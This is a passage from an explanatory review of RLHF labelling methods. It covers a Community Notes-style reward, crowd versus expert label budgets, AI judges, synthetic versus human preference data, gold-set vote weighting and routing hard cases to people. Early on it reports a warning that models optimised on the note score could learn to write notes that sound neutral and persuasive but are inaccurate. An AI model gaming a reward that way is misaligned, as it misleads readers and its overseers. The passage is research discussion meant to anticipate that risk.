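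Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels, so a large group can outweigh a small one. A reward based on the note term would favour answers that opposing groups both accept, so the proposal is relevant to language models well beyond fact-checking. Training on this reward would also optimise the note term much harder than human writers do. Li and colleagues warn that language models could learn to write notes that sound neutral and persuasive but are inaccurate. They also expect bland notes if developers only maximise the score, and suggest also rewarding some novelty.

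Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the training method. The closest experiment is the earlier work on Supernotes, which used a similar score to choose between finished texts. De and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini combine existing notes on a post into 100 candidate notes. A neural network trained on 2.1 million ratings then predicted how a random sample of raters would judge each candidate, and the Community Notes formula turned the predictions into a note term. The system removed candidates that failed checks for neutral language, speculation, length and links, then picked the remaining one with the highest score.

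On 100 posts, participants preferred the chosen note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. Much of this advantage may have come from the language model's writing, because existing notes were often fragmentary. A second comparison isolated the scoring better by testing the chosen note against an ordinary summary by the same language model. Participants rated the chosen note as more helpful 61.5% of the time, so the predicted note term helped select notes that people liked.

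Choosing the best of 100 candidates is much weaker optimisation than training a model on millions of its own outputs. The participants also judged helpfulness, quality and clarity, so they could have missed a persuasive factual error. To find out whether the note term is a safe reward, researchers would have to train a language model on it and have specialists check whether the notes become less accurate as their scores rise.

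## Correcting cheap labels with a few expert ones on a fixed budget

Methods that correct crowd labels without using expert labels treat a mistake that most raters share as the right answer. A small set of expert labels can expose such a mistake, but the same money could have bought more crowd labels. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many labels of each kind to buy and which pairs of answers to use them on.

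### Several labels on one pair, or one label on several

Suppose raters are right 70% of the time and a developer can afford three labels. If all three raters judge the same pair, their majority is right 78% of the time. The value of a label grows with (2 × accuracy − 1)², the measure used earlier to compare careful and careless labels. By that measure, labelling three different pairs once each is worth more (3 × 0.16 = 0.48) than a majority label on one pair (0.32).

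Spreading labels across more pairs is better than repeating them on the same pairs at any label accuracy above 50%, as long as new pairs cost nothing. If new pairs do cost something, repeating labels can be better. The last column of the table shows how much a new pair has to cost, on top of a $1 label, before getting three labels on one pair is the better use of the budget.

| Rater accuracy | Three pairs, one label each | One pair, majority of three | Break-even cost of a new pair |
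|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.03 | 0.02 | $0.62 |
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.32 | $0.97 |
| 85% | 1.47 | 0.77 | $2.48 |
| 95% | 2.43 | 0.97 | $9.05 |

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached a similar conclusion for classifiers, such as those that sort images. They proved that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times if the workers' quality is above a threshold. Their advice assumes that unlabelled examples are almost free. Earlier studies they review found that repeated labelling is useful when workers fall below a quality threshold, and that the best choice also depends on the cost of new examples and on how complex a pattern the classifier can learn.

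Careless raters are harder to find when each item has only one label. Dawid and Skene's method compares raters who judged the same items, so with one label per item it estimates that every rater is perfectly accurate. Khetan and colleagues instead train a classifier on the raw labels, estimate each rater's accuracy from how often the rater's labels match its predictions, and retrain it with more weight on labels from accurate raters.

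Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time on a choice between two options. A worker who never makes a mistake will agree with it about 90% of the time, and one who guesses at random about 50%. After 100 labels from each, chance typically moves these figures by only 3 to 5 points, so the two workers are easy to tell apart. But this method, like Dawid and Skene's, fails if most workers make the same mistake.

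Developers also need several labels per item when they want to know how opinion divides on it, because one label can't show a 60–40 split. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that variation among human labels isn't necessarily noise to remove, and that the best way to allocate labels depends on the aim.

Developers can also get more from single labels by choosing which answers to compare. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated 100 items with hidden values and tried several ways of pairing them. Their best method works like a chess tournament in which each round's pairings depend on earlier results. It favours close matches by looking for pairs with a high p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that one item beats the other. This value is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 for a match that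 one side should win 95% of the time. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better.

That is a large saving, but it comes from a simulation that involved no real people and ranked only 100 fixed items. A reward model has to score answers that were not in its training data. Each round of the method also depends on the results of the previous one, which slows down a large labelling project.

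### What a few dozen expert labels can settle

A gold set can be very small if it only has to show which raters to trust. In an earlier example, two raters who always chose the more polished answer appeared infallible, and an accurate third rater appeared careless. If an expert labelled 50 of the answer pairs correctly, the accurate rater would match about 45 of the expert's labels, and the other two would each match about 30. At $10 a label, the check would cost $500.

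Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe a similar use for ratings from a chatbot's own users, who sometimes see two replies and click the better one. They propose taking the replies from two models of different strength. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often, while careless ones should split evenly:

share of choices for the stronger model = 0.5 + η(μ − 0.5)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ = 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. We can't distinguish these cases from clicks alone, so Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ.

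A few dozen expert labels give only a rough estimate of μ. With 50 labels and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. If a user chooses the stronger model 56% of the time, their attentiveness η is 0.6 when μ is 0.60 but 0.35 when μ is 0.67. An estimate of 0.53 for μ would require an η of 2, which is impossible. But the ranking of users stays the same as long as μ is the same for everyone and above one half. A small expert sample is therefore enough to drop the least attentive users, but not to measure each user's attentiveness precisely.

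### Labels from AI models

Developers can also use a language model, often called an AI judge, to choose the better of two answers to a question. Each label can cost a cent or less. The model's labels change little when the same comparison is repeated, so its mistakes are more likely to be bias than noise.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI judge's bias as any difference between the probability that the judge prefers an answer and the probability that people do. By that definition, a judge that catches a factual error most people miss is also biased. The definition works better for matters of taste, where people's wishes are the standard, than for matters of fact.

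Adding AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites research in which correlated errors reduced a panel of judges to a few effective votes. By the earlier formula for raters with correlated errors, 32 judges with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent ones.

Some human labels can be used to correct the AI judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a fixed set of correct labels is usually better used to calibrate a whole panel than to pick the most accurate judges. Calibration adjusts each judge's stated confidence to match how often it is right. *DIAL* (2026) combines up to 21 AI judges with a small number of human comparisons. This worked well even when the human comparisons alone were too few to give a finite Bradley–Terry score, as happens when one item has won every comparison. When AI judgements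 were also scarce, using the human comparisons to update the judges' consensus helped more.

### Human and synthetic data at the same price

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared what the same amount of money buys from people and from AI models. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30. For the synthetic data, a small language model wrote conversations, each with two possible replies, and a larger model judged each pair 32 times. The majority judgment became the label. Each synthetic pair cost about $0.01 for general helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries. A budget of $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

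The team trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data. It first trained them to imitate the preferred answers, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The team then measured how often each model's answers beat reference answers on 2,048 test prompts, according to another AI judge.

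The gains from synthetic data mostly levelled off after the first few hundred dollars. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000, and the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human data helped little at these budgets. On helpfulness, it became competitive only at $13,000, enough for 10,000 pairs, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, it was still behind at $13,000.

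A small amount of human data can also do harm. The table shows how one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, did at summarising after training on different amounts of human data.

| Spent on human labels | Pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 41% |
| $300 | 230 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 769 | 28% |
| $7,800 | 6,000 | 42% |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 52% |
| $15,600 | 12,000 | 53% |

The team suggests, plausibly, that a few hundred examples disturbed an ability the model already had, and that improving on that ability took several thousand more. The other two models could hardly summarise before training, so they had little ability to lose.

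The source of the human labels also mattered. Models trained on HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, improved steadily as the budget grew. Models trained on SHP, where preferences are inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, ended up worse than before training. Anthropic's crowd labels fell in between, even though the prompts in the helpfulness test came from the same collection. Filtering SHP by topic and score didn't close the gap. Reddit scores also reflect humour and visibility, so they are a poor measure of which answer is more helpful.

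The earlier budget formula predicts this early plateau for a cheap, biased source, because the source's error can't fall below its squared bias. But the synthetic answers all came from one small language model, and the policies learned to imitate them, so the quality of those answers may have limited how well the policies performed. The experiment compared whole datasets with different prompts, answers and labels, so it can't isolate the effect of the labels.

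Its cost figures give firmer support for judging each pair only once. Writing all the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while judging each one 32 times cost $1,053. By the break-even table, repeat judgements made little sense when new pairs cost so little. A single judgement matched the majority of the 32 about 92% of the time. Judging each pair once would have cut the cost to about a twentieth of a cent per pair, although cheaper labels are of little use once extra data has stopped helping.

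The exact prices are less certain. The $1.30 figure is based on what Anthropic paid for a different set of conversations in 2022. The results held for prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per label, but a specialist might charge $10, so 10,000 labels would cost $100,000. The team used only the general part of HelpSteer3 and left out the parts labelled by annotators with specialist backgrounds, so the study compares AI labels with labels from trained annotators and crowds, but not from experts.

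The results also depend on an AI judge, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the AI model that labelled the synthetic data. In a check on 50 helpfulness comparisons, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. This is reassuring for such a small sample, but it doesn't rule out a modest bias toward the synthetic data.

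### Using a gold set to weight crowd votes

Banerjee and colleagues also spent $13,000 on mixtures of human and synthetic data, putting 95% to 99% of the money into human labels. On average, the mixtures almost never beat the better of the two pure sources. For one model's summaries, every mixture won 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

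Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, got better results by giving each label its own weight. They trained reward models on 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena and used a separate gold set to decide how much each vote should count:

training loss = Σ w_i × (Bradley–Terry loss on vote i)

All the weights start at 1. The system trains the reward model for a while, measures its loss on the gold set, and calculates how that loss would have changed if each vote had counted slightly more. It raises the weights of votes that helped, lowers those of votes that hurt, and continues. For a single training step, the effect is roughly

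change in gold-set loss per unit of weight = −(step size) × (push from the gold set · push from vote i)

A push is the direction in which a set of labels moves the reward model's parameters. The dot product of two pushes measures how much they point the same way.

Suppose a reward model has two parameters, one for the value of correctness and one for the value of style, and both start at zero. In the gold set, experts choose correct answers over wrong ones of equal style, which pushes the parameters by (0.5, 0). A crowd vote for a plain, correct answer over a polished, wrong one pushes them by (0.5, −0.5). The dot product of the two pushes is 0.25, so the vote's weight rises. A vote for the polished, wrong answer gives −0.25, so its weight falls. A vote for the more polished of two correct answers gives zero, so its weight stays the same. Weights can't go below zero, so the method can ignore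 a mistaken vote but can't reverse it.

The actual system looks ahead many training steps, usually 5% to 10% of the run. Looking ahead only one step worked significantly worse, which may explain why some earlier attempts at weighting failed.

The clearest test used a gold set of 6,796 pairs in science, mathematics and programming. Some labels came from HelpSteer3 annotators with relevant degrees or work experience, and the rest from comparisons based on whether a mathematical solution was correct. On another 6,796 pairs of the same kind, the average loss was 0.6631 without weights and 0.5572 with them, compared with 0.693 for giving each choice a 50% chance. These losses mean that the model typically gave the right choice a 51.5% chance without weights and a 57.3% chance with them. The small reward model had therefore learned almost nothing from the unweighted crowd votes that it could use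 confidently on these questions. Weighting the same votes improved its predictions, but not enough to make it reliable.

A developer could also train directly on gold labels, so Driss and colleagues compared this with using them to adjust the weights. At every budget they tested, from about 1,700 to 6,796 specialist pairs, they got the lowest test loss by using 250 pairs to adjust the weights and training on the rest. This is practical because 250 labels at $10 each cost only $2,500.

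They next combined 45,000 crowd votes with 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which matched the original votes on 68% of the pairs that both had judged. Without weights, the combined labels produced a worse reward model than the crowd votes alone. With weights, they produced a better one than either source alone.

The gold set in that test is called Expert because its prompts are difficult, but its labels are ordinary Arena votes. The result therefore shows that weighted AI labels can help predict crowd votes on hard questions, but not that they help predict specialists' judgements. The test set also had only 547 pairs.

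The weights also carry over to larger models. The team learned them with a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters, then used them unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all of which did better than when trained without weights. A simple formula that predicts a vote's weight from the text of the prompt and answers also worked on votes it had not been fitted to, so a developer could learn the weights on a sample and use the formula to weight a much larger collection.

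### What the theorem on biased labels requires

Driss and colleagues also prove a theorem about cheap labels with a consistent bias. They assume that about half the cheap labels are correct and the rest have a systematic error of size δ that depends on an irrelevant feature. The developer has unlimited cheap labels but only a fixed number of gold ones, possibly as few as four.

If the developer trains on all the cheap labels and then fine-tunes on the gold set, the error stays above some fixed multiple of δ², however many cheap labels there are. If the developer instead uses the gold set to choose the best subset of the cheap labels, the error falls to zero as the number of cheap labels grows.

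The theorem depends on strong conditions. It assumes that the model is a linear regression with more features than examples, that the gold labels are perfect, and that the chosen subset is less than half of the pool, so that an entirely correct subset of that size almost certainly exists. The developer also has to find the best of all possible subsets. There are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose 40 labels out of 100, which is too many to try them all. The theorem doesn't cover the step-by-step method the team used in practice.

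Four gold labels are enough because only two of the model's coefficients affect its predictions. A reward model's scores have to reflect many more qualities, and a gold set without medical questions can't show which medical votes are wrong. The theorem also doesn't help when every cheap label has the same error, because there is then no correct subset to choose.

### Why the two studies agree

This success is compatible with the failure of Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures, because Driss and colleagues' mixture also failed until they weighted it. In plain mixing, each source's influence depends on how many labels it supplies, not its share of the budget. Spending 5% of a helpfulness budget on labels that cost a penny each buys nearly seven of them for each human label.

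Suppose 80% of people prefer a correct answer to a polished one, but an AI judge chooses it only 60% of the time. With seven AI labels per human label, the correct answer gets 62.5% of the combined labels. Even if 99% of the budget goes to human labels, the remaining 1% buys about 1.3 AI labels for each human one, and the correct answer's share is 69%.

The studies seem to disagree about which source is better on its own, but they used different numbers of labels. At $1.30 each, the 45,000 votes that beat Gemini's labels would have cost $58,500, far more than the largest human budget in *Human or Synthetic?*. The tests may also have favoured different sources. Driss and colleagues tested prediction of Arena votes on the Expert set, while Banerjee and colleagues used an AI judge.

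Nobody has yet applied learned weights to the data from Banerjee and colleagues, who themselves suggest testing small amounts of targeted human data. Driss and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward models, so it is unknown whether the weights also reduce over-optimisation. Four of the seven members of Driss's team are affiliated with Arena, which has an interest in showing that its votes are valuable. Separate test sets make the gains credible, but an independent replication would be worth more than another experiment by the same group.

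### Sending only the hard cases to people

Another approach is to let AI models label everything and pay people to correct the doubtful cases. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in four steps:

1. An AI model labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from those labels. The system then sorts the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one.
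3. Pairs with a large positive gap keep their AI labels, and pairs with a strongly negative gap have their labels reversed. People label pairs near the bottom of the ranking that are not clear enough to reverse.
4. The reward model trains again on the human labels and the most confident AI labels, and the process repeats.

Wang and colleagues used the same gap to find the worst fifth of Anthropic's crowd labels. The team, mostly at Microsoft, reports that its method matched full human labelling on two datasets with only 6% to 7% of the human work. For 100,000 pairs at $1.30 each, that would reduce the cost of human labelling from $130,000 to about $8,500. Policies trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on the fully human labels.

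These savings are impressive, but the standard was agreement with the datasets' own human labels. One of these datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contains many mistakes, so matching its labels is a modest goal. The policies may have been better partly because the AI labels were cleaner than the human ones.

The method's main weakness is that it can miss the AI judge's systematic errors. Suppose the judge mislabels 1,500 of 10,000 pairs, 1,000 at random and 500 because it always prefers the more polished answer. The reward model learns the same preference, so those 500 pairs have large positive gaps and nobody checks them. If people label the 650 most doubtful pairs, they may correct many of the random errors but none of the systematic ones. A random sample of 650 pairs would include about 33 of the systematic errors, enough for someone to notice the pattern.

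Xu and colleagues ask people to check some of the confident pairs, but the checked pairs make up less than 0.1% of the dataset, or fewer than ten pairs in this example. Checking so few would reveal an AI model that had misunderstood the task, but would probably miss a bias that affects one pair in twenty.

Random samples also allow a developer to measure the bias. *Metric Match* (2026) notes that methods for correcting AI labels usually collect human labels on a random subset. The best known, prediction-powered inference, can estimate an average as follows:

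corrected average = AI average over all pairs + average of (human label − AI label) over the random sample

Suppose an AI judge chooses the longer answer in 70% of all pairs. In a random sample that people also label, the judge chooses the longer answer 71% of the time and people choose it 60% of the time. Subtracting this 11-point difference from 70% gives a corrected figure of 59%. If people had labelled only the hard cases, the difference would reflect the judge's error on those cases and not on the whole dataset.

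An AI judge that often disagrees with people can replace few of their labels. When each answer wins about half the time and AI labels are unlimited, the best version of this correction reduces the number of human labels needed by a share of (2 × agreement − 1)². That is 64% at 90% agreement, but only 13% at the 68% agreement that Gemini reached on Arena votes. The formula applies to estimating an average, not to training a reward model.

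Later methods try to learn which pairs need a human label. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, which predicts how well a reward model would perform with different splits of the pairs between people and AI models, then uses the split with the best predicted result. Its experiments covered reward models and best-of-N sampling, but not policy training. *Who Should We Listen to More?* adds that the split also affects whose preferences the data represents accurately. If an AI judge predicts most users' preferences well, spending the remaining money on a minority's comparisons may help more than spreading it evenly.

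For Skywork's dataset, Liu and colleagues also focused on the kinds of pairs their reward model handled worst, but they had AI models do most of that labelling.

Labeling a few hundred pairs and inferring labels for the rest of the dataset can save even more. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) infers them with a small classifier trained on the language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation, a policy trained this way, using one-hundredth of the original labels, beat one trained on all 50,000 in 76% of comparisons. With DPO as the training method, however, the policy trained on inferred labels lost to the one trained on the original labels, which suggests that how much label noise is acceptable can depend on the training method.

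### A gold set passes on its own bias

A gold set moves the result towards the judgement of whoever labelled it, whether it is used to select raters, adjust weights or correct individual pairs. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies show how much the choice of expert can matter. If psychiatrist C had labelled the gold set, thousands of cheap labels would have reinforced C's standard, with more weight on crowd votes for replies that explicitly reminded users that they came from an AI system. Psychiatrist A's labels would have given those votes much less support.

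A test on held-out labels from the same person would not reveal this, because the gold set and the test set would share the same bias and the loss would fall in either case. The tests by Driss and colleagues have this limitation, since they split each collection into one part for steering and one for testing. In some of their runs, further adjustment improved the fit to the gold set but worsened the test results, so a small gold set can also pass on its random errors.

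Developers seldom publish enough information for outsiders to judge the danger. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found most major RLHF papers give no figures for inter-rater agreement in their methods sections. A developer can check for the problem by having two experts with different outlooks label the same gold pairs. A budget for 250 gold labels then covers 125 pairs, and the experts' disagreements show which of the crowd's apparent errors depend on the choice of expert.
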